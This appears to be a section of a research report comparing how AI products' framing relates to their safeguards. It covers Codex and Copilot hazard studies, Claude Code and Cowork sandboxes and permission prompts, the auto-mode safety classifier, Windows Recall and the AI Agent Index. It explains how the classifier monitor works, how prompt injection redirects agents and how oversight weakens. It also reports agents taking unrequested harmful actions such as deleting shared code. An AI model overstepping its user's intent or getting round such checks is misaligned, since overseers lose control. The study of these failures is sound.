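*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI assessed these risks using a method borrowed from industries such as defence. The analysts first measured Codex's capabilities to estimate how likely each hazard was. They then rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination of the two ratings determined whether the risk was acceptable.

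In one of Khlaaf and colleagues' sample hazards, a programmer enters code with a bug, Copilot adds more defects, and the resulting program endangers its users' security and privacy. They rated this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. A 2B risk is unacceptable, and the operator should stop and fix it immediately. They expected security scanning, training against malicious suggestions and better documentation to lower the rating to 2C. A 2C risk is still undesirable, and senior managers have to decide whether to accept it.

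By contrast, they rated the hazard of someone using Codex to build a weapons system 1E. The harm would be catastrophic, but they considered it improbable because Codex could write only small, tightly specified pieces of code. Ordinary coding mistakes therefore ranked above weapons development. A developer that based its safeguards on these ratings would have worked on insecure code first, even though presenting Codex as a productivity tool or warning about weapons would draw little attention to that problem.

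Khlaaf and colleagues also proposed limits on the number of requests, filters on outputs, and short delays to encourage programmers to review suggestions. They listed classifiers to block malicious requests as a long-term measure. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much each control would reduce the risk.

### How often Copilot wrote insecure code

In August 2021, two months after Copilot's launch, Pearce and colleagues published the kind of larger study that the Codex researchers had asked for. They wrote 89 incomplete programs, each designed so that a careless completion could introduce a particular security weakness. For most of the programs, they chose the weakness from a public list of the 25 most dangerous. They asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each program and discarded those that would not run. They checked the remaining 1,689 programs with CodeQL, GitHub's own security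 scanner, or by hand when CodeQL could not check them.

About 41% of the programs were vulnerable. Among the completions that Copilot ranked first, which a novice is likely to accept, 39% were vulnerable. In the main experiment, 50% of the C programs were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs. In one scenario, Copilot had to write C code that would safely list the contents of a folder named by the user. All 21 usable completions were vulnerable, so an attacker might have been able to run a command by typing it in place of a folder name.

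Pearce and colleagues checked each program only for the weakness that its scenario targeted, and they gave Copilot the benefit of the doubt when a completion was unfinished. Both choices lower the 41% figure. But the researchers deliberately chose situations where mistakes were possible, so the figure does not apply to all code from Copilot. They also had no comparison group of programmers writing the same code without help, so although Copilot often made mistakes in these situations, the study does not show that it made software less secure overall.

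*Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, a later study from 2023, examined code that developers had actually put into their projects. According to a 2025 review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development*, 24.5% of the JavaScript snippets had security issues. The review also describes a test in which newer versions of Copilot did better but still produced some insecure code.

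These figures are for suggestions that a programmer can reject. OpenAI now uses the name Codex for a coding agent, and agents can run code before anyone reads it. Today's models may well make fewer mistakes than the 2021 Copilot, but each mistake could do more damage if nobody checks the code. The older rates are therefore a poor estimate of the risk from agents in 2026.

### Published weights and withdrawable services

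Whether GPT-2 or Copilot had stricter safeguards depends on the date. GPT-2's were stricter in the spring of 2019, because only OpenAI and its partners had the full model. From November 2019 it had almost none, because its weights were public and OpenAI could not recall them. Copilot's model stayed on a server, so its operator could limit requests, change the model or shut the service down, even after GitHub had opened it to every developer.

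A staged release also protects the public only while the weights stay private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as an online service in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days later, before the company planned to publish them.

The form of release therefore explains much of the difference between GPT-2 and Copilot, and that difference is the opposite of what the claim about framing predicts. Codex, the model behind Copilot, was more capable than GPT-2 and had a friendlier description, but OpenAI kept more control over it. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the description. Between 2019 and 2021, OpenAI started selling access to its models, the models became much more expensive to run, and the company gained experience with misuse. Any of these changes could have led OpenAI to keep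 Codex on a server, regardless of how GitHub described the product.

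## Claude as chatbot, coding agent and office agent

Unlike Copilot, which suggested code and left the programmer to run it, Anthropic's agents run code themselves. The company's Claude models power a chatbot for the general public (claude.ai), a coding agent for software developers (Claude Code), and an agent for office tasks such as sorting files and drafting reports (Claude Cowork). Anthropic built all three on the same family of models, so differences in company policy or models can't easily explain differences in their safeguards.

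Anthropic introduced the agents Claude Code and Cowork as ways to get work done. If framing an agent as a productivity tool leads to weak controls, both should have launched with them.

### Controls at launch

The claude.ai chatbot can also run code and create files. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of the three designs, it does this in a container, a sealed-off compartment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The chatbot can't open files on the user's computer, so its mistakes can do little damage there, but this also limits the work it can do. The container mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps customers separate from one another.

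Claude Code runs on the developer's computer and can use its files, network and shell, the program that carries out typed commands. At launch it could read files freely, but it needed the user's approval to change a file, run a command or use the network.

Cowork followed on January 12, 2026. Anthropic's launch post, *Cowork*, described it as a way for "anyone—not just developers" to work with Claude as programmers did in Claude Code, and said that the two products had the same foundations. The first version ran inside a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. On the real computer, the agent could see only a settings folder and a folder the user had chosen. Passwords and other credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. Anthropic also said that Claude would ask before any significant action.

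Anthropic published its reasons for this design four months after the launch, but there is earlier evidence of the design itself. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026), published on launch day, the programmer Willison described Cowork as essentially Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a sandbox that the user didn't have to set up. He later added that he had used Claude Code to examine the app and had found the virtual machine.

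| Product | Expected users | What it can reach | Defaults at launch | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | General public | A temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, uploaded files, and online services the user connects | Code runs in a container with no access to the user's computer | File creation from September 2025; Cowork's abilities in ordinary conversations from September 2026 |
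| Claude Code | Software developers | Files, shell and network on the user's computer | Free reading; user approval for file changes, commands and network access | Built-in sandbox; automated approval as an option from March 2026 and as the default from August |
| Claude Cowork | Office workers and other non-programmers | Folders the user chooses, and online services the user connects | Full virtual machine; user approval for significant actions | Part of the agent moved outside the virtual machine; optional control of the user's screen from March 2026; cloud sessions from July; automated approval as the default on most paid plans from late October |

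### The expected user as the reason

An approval prompt protects a user only if the user understands what the agent is asking to do. Anthropic expected the average Claude Code user to be a developer who could read shell commands and already installed software from untrusted sources several times a week. That developer could probably judge a request to delete a folder. An office worker shown a command that finds and deletes every temporary file might see only a line of symbols and not know whether it would delete anything else.

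Anthropic concluded that the boundary should be absolute and always on when the typical user lacks the expertise to approve exceptions. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and a user can approve exceptions. In the first version of Cowork, no part of the system could grant exceptions. Anthropic considers it a failure either to slow experts down too much or to trust non-experts too much.

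The virtual machine also had drawbacks. If it failed to start, Cowork stopped working, and it prevented a company's own security software from monitoring the agent. Administrators could retrieve a log afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledged that this was not the same as live monitoring. Cowork had the stricter environment-level safeguard, but employers who relied on monitoring their computers had less oversight of Cowork than of ordinary software.

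Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that a virtual machine's isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does through the access a user has granted. If Cowork has permission to send email, for example, it can send the wrong email even from a secure sandbox. The guide tells users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned, rather than expect to check every command.

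At launch, Anthropic also advised users to watch for signs of prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions in a web page or file to redirect an agent. Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. Anthropic's reasoning was inconsistent, because it did not expect office workers to judge a shell command but still relied on them to notice an attack, which may be harder.

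### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code's permission prompts became less effective over time. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. The company calls this approval fatigue and says it appeared within weeks.

Its first response was a sandbox that let Claude Code change files in the project folder but blocked network access by default. Because the agent could do less damage in the sandbox, it could run most commands without asking. Permission prompts fell by 84%, but this figure doesn't show how much harm the sandbox prevented.

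A high approval rate suggests weak oversight but can't prove it, because most of the requests may be harmless. Suppose Claude Code makes 1,000 requests and 20 are dangerous. One developer reads them all and rejects the 20 dangerous ones, along with 50 harmless ones that would waste time. Another rejects 70 at random without reading any. Both approve 93%, but the first catches every dangerous request and the second catches one or two on average. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how many dangerous requests each one stopped.

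Anthropic later measured this in an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

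This is much stronger evidence of weak oversight than the approval rate. The decline over a session is also consistent with approval fatigue. The exact percentage may not apply to ordinary work, though. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. But they knew they were being evaluated, although not on what, which might have made them more careful.

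Anthropic also compared permission prompts with plans, in which Claude describes its intended work before starting. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of plans. Users evidently don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan because it uses the wrong design, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

Some users had largely stopped reviewing commands. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to approve certain shell commands automatically, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. The default at launch is therefore weak evidence of how much control these users had.

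Experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the overall direction of the work instead of each step. Anthropic warns that this kind of supervision also depends on a user who is technical and attentive enough to notice when something goes wrong.

Anthropic had expected developers to have enough expertise to judge commands, and many probably did. But they didn't pay enough attention, which expertise doesn't guarantee when someone has to answer the same sort of question dozens of times a day.

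### From approval prompts to automated checks

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to allow an action. Until then, Claude Code's default permissions had been "purposefully conservative", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode was optional at first.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without this check. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the action again with more detailed reasoning, which clears many false alarms. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations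 can't influence its decision. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so small a sample the true rate could be quite different. The company said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checked every action, and no substitute for careful review of high-stakes systems.

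But few users were that careful. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the researchers had planted. It stopped 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier would have allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

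Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code subscriptions on August 14. By November, it had extended this default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

Safety was only one reason for the change. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It also reports that business customers using auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first.

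Anthropic replaced a control that took up customers' time with one that ran in the background, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 in 2022. The experiment suggests that Claude Code's background check caught far more than the prompts it replaced. Presenting a capability as a productivity tool may therefore affect the kind of safeguard a company prefers, even where it doesn't weaken the safeguards overall.

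Anthropic treated Claude Code's small failures as a reason to add controls, unlike NASA's engineers with the O-rings. It kept an internal log of the agent's mistakes, such as deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, and used it to design auto mode. In its May 2026 account, Anthropic also acknowledges security failures across its products and describes design changes it made in response to several of them.

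### How Cowork's boundary changed

Anthropic loosened parts of Cowork's boundary after launch. It moved the program that directs the agent outside the virtual machine so Claude could still respond when the virtual machine failed. The agent still ran code inside, and Anthropic judged that the change had little effect on security. It also moved some add-on tools outside, where they were easier to audit and could work with other programs on the computer.

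Anthropic made a larger change on March 23, ten weeks after launch. According to its *Release notes*, subscribers to its individual paid plans could now let Claude point, click and type on their screens, in both Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic says this feature has no sandbox between Claude and what is on the screen, although Claude asks for permission before using each application. Users have to grant this access, so the original boundary still applies to those who don't.

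In July, Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, now the standard arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a temporary sandbox for each session, much like the one behind claude.ai. The agent can reach a user's files only through the desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. The sandbox separates the agent's code from the user's computer more completely than a virtual machine on that computer did, but the files the agent opens now go through Anthropic's servers.

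On September 16, Anthropic announced that it was combining the chatbot and the office agent into one product, as Hall reported in *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat* (2026). Anthropic assured users in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, "You keep the final say." Manual approval was the default at the time, according to *Cowork and chat become one Claude* (2026) by Vonk, a blogger who used both products. Vonk supported that default but pointed out that a person could change the setting once for a conversation and then forget about it.

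Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its apps, including on individual plans. Large organisations on its Enterprise plan still start with manual approval, so the customers most likely to have an IT department get a more cautious default than home users do. The expected user's skill doesn't easily explain that difference. Anthropic had explained it when it changed Claude Code's default, saying that administrators needed time to review the change.

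The two agents still differ in how they handle deletions. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork needs the user's explicit permission in every mode before it permanently deletes a file. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier decides on most deletions.

### Two productivity tools with different boundaries

Anthropic introduced Claude Code and Cowork with the same kind of framing and built them with much of the same software, but Cowork, the office product, launched with the stricter boundary. This is evidence against the strong claim that the way a capability is introduced decides its safeguards. The expected user is a better explanation of the difference, and the one Anthropic gave.

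Claude Code and Cowork differed in more than their expected users. Anthropic built Cowork after Claude Code and could apply what it had learned about approval fatigue. The nature of the work might explain why Anthropic then gave Claude Code a lighter sandbox instead of a full virtual machine, which experience alone would not explain. A coding agent often needs the developer's own tools and a network connection, while an agent that renames receipts can work in a single folder. Anthropic might have given developers the looser boundary for this reason even if it had thought them no better than office workers at judging commands.

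A launch description can still affect safeguards by changing the expected audience, even when the productivity framing stays the same. Before Cowork existed, people were already using Claude Code for all kinds of work besides programming, with safeguards meant for programmers. When Anthropic presented much the same agent as a product for everyone, it added a stricter boundary because it expected different users.

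### Whether the benefits justified the access

A defender of the claim could reply that the choice of sandbox is a detail. Anthropic gave both agents access to people's computers and released them widely, and it was perhaps willing to do so because it saw them as productivity tools. On this view, the framing had already determined whether Anthropic would release the agents, and its expectations about users affected only how it contained them.

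Anthropic's account gives this reply some support. The company writes that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the downside of not deploying them grows until the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided the products can be made safe. The benefits of a productivity tool are easy to see in this calculation because they are the reason for building the tool.

Cowork's release was also fast. Nolan's *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026) reported that it was first available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic opened it to $20 subscribers four days later and to business customers a week after that. OpenAI had taken almost nine months to release all of GPT-2. Four days is too short to learn much about how people misuse a product, so starting with the more expensive plans was probably not much of a safeguard. In the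 launch post, Anthropic said it was releasing Cowork early to find out what people would use it for.

But a company can weigh benefits against risks without letting how it labels a product decide the result. Anthropic also warned Cowork's first users that the agent could delete their files if instructed to, and it did engineering work to limit the damage. The same kind of calculation led the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release. To test whether the framing made the difference for Claude Code and Cowork, a researcher would need an agent that a company had introduced as a danger, with equal capabilities and the same access to people's computers. None of the three products in this comparison fits that description.

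Anthropic has also become willing to give Claude more access over time. The company says that in mid-2025 it would have rejected out of hand giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that a year later such access was routine. Claude Code was a productivity tool throughout that year, so its framing alone can't explain the change. Anthropic credits better safeguards and model training, along with the growing value of the work. Its staff may also have become used to the risk. The company's account doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

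## Windows Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and presented it as a memory aid. The Windows feature saves images of a user's screen and lets the user search them. Critics soon called it surveillance and said it would help data thieves, and by the end of September Microsoft had redesigned its protections. The company and the basic function stayed the same, so Recall comes close to the before-and-after comparison that Section 1 proposed. However, the new description came from outside Microsoft.

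### A "photographic memory" for office workers

*Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, by Microsoft executives Nadella and Mehdi (2024), presented Recall on May 20 as a solution to the everyday frustration of searching for a file, email or web page from a few days earlier. A colleague showed how she had used it to find a blue dress for her grandmother and a slide with a purple chart for a product pitch. Microsoft's *Accelerating innovation*, a post for business customers on the same day, put Recall under the heading "Unlocking productivity superpowers" and cited a study in which AI saved employees ten hours a month on routine tasks such as finding content.

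Every few seconds, Recall took a picture of the screen, which Microsoft called a snapshot. AI models on the computer extracted the text, identified what the images showed and added the results to an index. The index linked related ideas, so a search for something blue could also find an item described as "peacock". Recall ran only on Copilot+ PCs, a new class of computer with a powerful AI chip, due to go on sale on June 18.

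Mehdi said Microsoft was taking "a very conservative approach" to users' data. The snapshots and the index stayed on the computer, and Microsoft promised not to train AI models on them. Users could pause Recall, delete snapshots, and exclude apps and websites. An employer's IT staff could stop Recall from saving anything.

The defaults were less conservative. Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that anyone who didn't click through Recall's settings while setting up the computer automatically authorised the snapshots. Microsoft warned in its own FAQ that Recall would not hide passwords or financial account numbers.

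The productivity framing may explain both the strengths and the gaps in Recall's safeguards. A memory aid is most useful if it was already recording before the user needed it, which is a reason to turn it on by default. Microsoft also concentrated on one privacy problem, the fear that the company would look at people's data. Storing the data locally addresses that fear but does little about a malicious program on the same computer. This fits the prediction in Section 2 that developers guard against the problem they name and overlook others. But Recall was a main selling point of computers that would reach shops in four weeks, and a tight deadline can produce gaps however a product is described.

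### How critics redescribed Recall

The first complaints were about what Recall was designed to do, not flaws in its code. On May 22, the BBC reported in *UK watchdog looking into Microsoft AI taking screenshots* that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, was asking Microsoft about its safeguards. Kris Shrishak, an adviser on AI and privacy, told the BBC that Recall could be a "privacy nightmare" and that people might avoid opening confidential documents. Jen Caltrider, who led a privacy team at Mozilla, said she would not use a computer running Recall for anything she wouldn't do "in front of a busload of strangers".

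The ICO was more measured. According to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Recall Triggers Enquiry From UK Data Regulator*, it said organisations should process personal data only as far as a specific purpose requires, and should reduce the risks before releasing a product. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Microsoft's main privacy enforcer in the European Union, also contacted the company. Meyer pointed out that European regulators generally don't accept automatic enrolment as consent. He also quoted the cybersecurity expert Eva Galperin on the problem of domestic abuse, where keeping data on one computer does little to protect a victim whose abuser can log in to it.

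Some critics connected Recall to broader concerns about AI. GZERO Media (2024) reported privacy experts' warnings that computers with built-in AI let large technology companies watch more of what people do. In *Total recall*, an article about the feature, Mishra quoted Meredith Whittaker, the head of the messaging app Signal, who had recently called concerns about surveillance and AI "two framings of the same thing".

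In a social media post about Recall, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that Microsoft had decided to build "essentially an infostealer" into Windows. An infostealer is a malicious program that steals passwords and other valuable data from a victim's computer.

Beaumont then tested this description by running Recall on an ordinary computer before its release. His *Stealing everything you’ve ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, which Willison (2024) summarised on June 1 under the same title, reported that Recall stored the text from the screen in an unencrypted database in the user's own folder. Several days of work took up only about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of it in seconds. When he ran a common infostealer on his own computer, Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to respond, by which time the infostealer had taken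 the Recall data.

Microsoft had told the BBC that a hacker would need to get hold of the device, unlock it and sign in, but Beaumont's test contradicted this. Full-drive encryption protects a stolen laptop, but once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including a malicious one. His criticism therefore corrected a factual claim about the product's security, in addition to applying a new label.

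### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced its changes in two posts in 2024. It published *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* on June 7 and updated it on June 13. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* followed on September 27.

| Protection | As announced in May 2024 | After the change | Date announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving snapshots | On unless the user turned it off | Off unless the user turns it on | June 7 |
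| Sign-in check | None beyond signing in to Windows | Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, before each use | June 7 |
| Encryption | Text readable by programs once the user signed in | Search index encrypted; snapshots decrypted only after the sign-in check | June 7 |
| Release | All Copilot+ PCs on June 18 | Volunteer testers in the Windows Insider Program first | June 13 |
| Isolation | No separate protected area | Snapshots and keys handled in a protected part of memory | September 27 |
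| Sensitive content | Passwords and account numbers not hidden | Filter for passwords, national ID numbers and credit card numbers, on by default | September 27 |
| Removal | Users could turn off snapshots | Users can remove Recall from Windows | September 27 |

The protected part of memory is an enclave, which even an administrator can't open. Recall searches the index inside the enclave and releases only the results the user asked for. The September post also described a stricter sign-in check. Users now had to register a face or fingerprint first, and could use a PIN only as a fallback. Microsoft said that its security team had spent months trying to break into the new version and that it had also hired an outside company to test it.

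Microsoft's decision to let users remove Recall reversed its position from earlier in September, when it said that an uninstall option some users had found was a bug.

Microsoft released Recall to testers in November 2024. Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reported that Microsoft would also remove it by default from Copilot+ PCs that organisations manage. The public release followed in April 2025, ten months late. OSNews quoted an Ars Technica review that judged this version much better than the original but still found it "creepy" to see confidential work and family photographs in the app.

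### Blocked apps and a new weakness

The opt-in gives a choice only to the computer's owner. One of the BBC's interviewees had asked in 2024 how people on a video call would consent to appearing in someone else's snapshots, and the redesign left that problem largely unsolved. If one person in a private chat turns Recall on, it can save everyone's messages.

In May 2025, Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11, as the security expert Schneier noted in *Signal Blocks Windows Recall*. Recall doesn't save films and other content with digital copy protection, so Signal applied the same protection to its own window. Signal complained that Microsoft had given developers no proper tool for blocking Recall, and argued that users who cared about privacy shouldn't have to sacrifice accessibility. The web browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks in July. All three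 outside companies added these safeguards because they considered Microsoft's insufficient.

In March 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah reported a way around the redesigned protections. According to TechSpot, his program, TotalRecall Reloaded, targets the ordinary Windows program that displays the results after the enclave has released them. It doesn't break the encryption or open the enclave, and it needs no administrator rights. Hagenah described the enclave as strong but the software around it as weak.

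The program usually has to wait for the user to pass the Windows Hello check, or prompt the user to do so. Windows Central reported that it can retrieve the most recent snapshots, or delete the whole database, without the check. Microsoft closed the case on April 3, four weeks after Hagenah's report. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that Microsoft considered the behaviour consistent with Recall's documented design, because the attacker must already be running software as the signed-in user.

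That is a defensible rule for deciding what counts as a flaw in Windows, because malicious software in that position can steal many other things. But Beaumont's infostealer was in the same position in 2024. Microsoft had also said in its September post that its time limit on access "restricts attempts by latent malware" to take advantage of a user's sign-in. Hagenah's program takes advantage of that sign-in, so the safeguard is weaker than readers of the post might have expected.

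### What caused the redesign

By June 7, critics had been calling Recall a privacy nightmare for 16 days, regulators had been asking questions for just as long, and Beaumont's findings had been public for about a week. All three are likely causes of Microsoft's changes to Recall, but the order of events doesn't show which of them mattered. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft makes Windows’ Recall feature opt-in following cybersecurity concerns* (2024) mentioned both the UK regulator and the researchers. Microsoft's June post mentioned neither, and said only that the company had heard "a clear signal" that it should make the choice easier and improve the safeguards.

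Microsoft made its first changes before any customer had Recall, so it can't have been responding to thefts from real users. Accidents often prompt such changes, but here Beaumont's experiment on his own computer did.

The content of the changes is more informative than their timing. Encrypting the index and moving it into an enclave closely match the weaknesses Beaumont found. Making Recall opt-in addresses the complaint about consent, although it also reduces the number of people whose data a thief could take. If Microsoft had only wanted to escape the word "surveillance", an off switch and a clearer explanation would have taken far less work than several months of engineering. The delay also suggests that the technical problems mattered. On June 7, Microsoft still planned to ship the improved version on June 18, but six days later it gave up that date. Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 24H2 hits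 pause button on Recall AI* reported that Microsoft needed more time to test the feature and fix the security risks.

The new description may still have contributed indirectly. People who thought of Recall as surveillance had a reason to look for its weaknesses, and other researchers could tell from the word "infostealer" what to test. On this account, the description led to the demonstration, which led to the safeguards. However, researchers routinely examine new Windows features, and someone would probably have found an unencrypted database of everything on the screen regardless of what Microsoft's critics called Recall.

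Microsoft's description of Recall hardly changed. Its June post still compared Recall to a "photographic memory", and so did its support page in 2026. Recall therefore went from weak default safeguards to fairly strong ones in about four months while its productivity framing stayed nearly the same. This counts against the strong claim that framing decides safeguards, at least if framing means the maker's description. It fits the first-defaults claim better, since the original defaults suited a memory aid and Microsoft then revised them under outside pressure. Microsoft edited its launch post, *Introducing Copilot+ PCs*, on June 17 to update the information about Recall, so the page is no longer an exact record of what the company wrote in May.

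Microsoft's wider promises about security are another possible cause. On May 3, 17 days before the launch, the company declared security its top priority under a programme called the Secure Future Initiative. Nadella, the chief executive, told all staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority. In the June post, Microsoft credited this programme for the new protections. *Microsoft revealed the latest updates of Recall for enhanced PC security* (Salmon, 2024) quotes a spokesperson who in October called Recall an example of the programme in practice.

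These promises can't be the whole explanation, because Microsoft made them before it announced Recall with an unencrypted database. Perhaps they came too late to affect a nearly finished product, or perhaps the staff who saw Recall as a search tool didn't think the promises applied to it, as the idea of technological frames would suggest. But the promises probably made the critics harder to ignore. Beaumont quoted Nadella's email and wrote that people would now find out whether he meant it. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pulls Back Wide Release of Criticized Windows AI Tool* (2024) opened by noting that the company was already facing scrutiny over its products' security.

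Researchers demonstrated a way to take Recall data in both 2024 and 2026, but Microsoft redesigned the product only the first time, so a demonstration alone was evidently not enough. The comparison is rough because the 2026 weakness was less serious. Recall was off by default, and the attacker usually had to wait for the user. Microsoft also had no launch date at risk in 2026 and had not just promised to put security first. The 2024 redesign probably required both a real flaw and the prospect of serious harm to Microsoft's reputation if it left the flaw alone, but two cases are too few to show how much each contributed.

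Newer products with a similar purpose started with tighter defaults. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT remember what people do on their Macs. Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity* reported that it is off by default for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and takes no pictures of the screen, though it does record clicks and typing. Microsoft is testing Context Vault, an app that TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* describes as a more limited alternative to Recall. *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) explains that users choose what to save and the app doesn't record their screens automatically. Both companies present these products as ways to find or finish work, much as Microsoft presented Recall. They may have learned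 from the reaction to Recall. If so, that criticism improved the initial defaults of later products without changing how companies describe them.

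## Safety disclosure across thirty AI agents

Recall was one company's product, and testing the claim that productivity framing and weaker safeguards tend to go together requires a count across many products. For agents, the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues first published in February 2026, comes closest. It records what developers disclose about safety but does not measure how well the safeguards work.

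### How the researchers built the Index

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate products and kept 30. Each had to be a general-purpose agent, open to the public, usable without engineering skills, and prominent. A product counted as prominent if it had at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 GitHub stars, or if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, had signed certain safety commitments, or belonged to certain industry groups. The cut-off date was December 31, 2025.

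Twelve of the 30 products are chat products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, which click and type on a user's behalf. The other 13 are enterprise products, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which businesses use to build agents for their own work.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, including its price and which actions need the user's approval. Eight of the fields concern safety: guardrails (limits on harmful actions), sandboxing, the kinds of risk the developer assessed, the results of the developer's own safety tests, outside testing, benchmark scores, programmes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

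Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and did not test the agents, so an empty field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

### Results by product type

| Product type | Products | From Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | Safety fields with no information |
|---|---|---|---|
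| Enterprise | 13 | 2 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 1 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 7 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| All | 30 | 10 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The counts of missing fields come from the final conference version, published in June 2026. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, put the share of missing fields at 63% for enterprise products, 64% for browser agents and 43% for chat products. Chat products did clearly better in both versions, but enterprise products and browser agents ranked in opposite order, so the difference between those two means little.

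Safety fields make up 18% of the AI Agent Index but 59% of its gaps. Nine products had published capability benchmark scores, while only five had published results from the developer's own safety tests. According to the Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the products had frontier levels of autonomy, but only four had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

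Many of the other developers pointed to tests of the underlying model. Those tests don't fully cover an agent's behaviour, which also depends on its tools, memory and permissions. For example, a model that refuses to write a scam email in a chat window might still forward a customer list when it runs as an agent and reads a web page with hidden instructions to do so.

### Certificates and optional guardrails

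Most of the safety material that enterprise vendors publish concerns compliance and data security. Across all three product types, 25 of the 30 products had at least one documented compliance standard, while only 15 referred to an AI safety framework. Common standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which deal with how a company protects information. Certification can reassure a buyer that the vendor controls which employees can read the buyer's records, but it normally doesn't cover whether an agent would send those records to a stranger after reading a malicious email.

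HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents from templates, is typical. HubSpot lists certifications and says an outside company tried to break into the product, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results. Customers limit the agents' behaviour mainly through the tools and user roles they allow.

Other vendors also leave much of the protection to customers. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI (with AgentKit) generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about any built-in protections. Seven of the 13 enterprise products had documented guardrail options but no documented sandbox.

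This changes who makes the safety decisions, and when. A Claude Code user who answers permission prompts decides about each action as it comes up. A business that builds an enterprise agent decides mostly in advance, and the agent may then start work whenever an email arrives, with nobody watching. HubSpot requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval, which avoids approval fatigue by removing human review.

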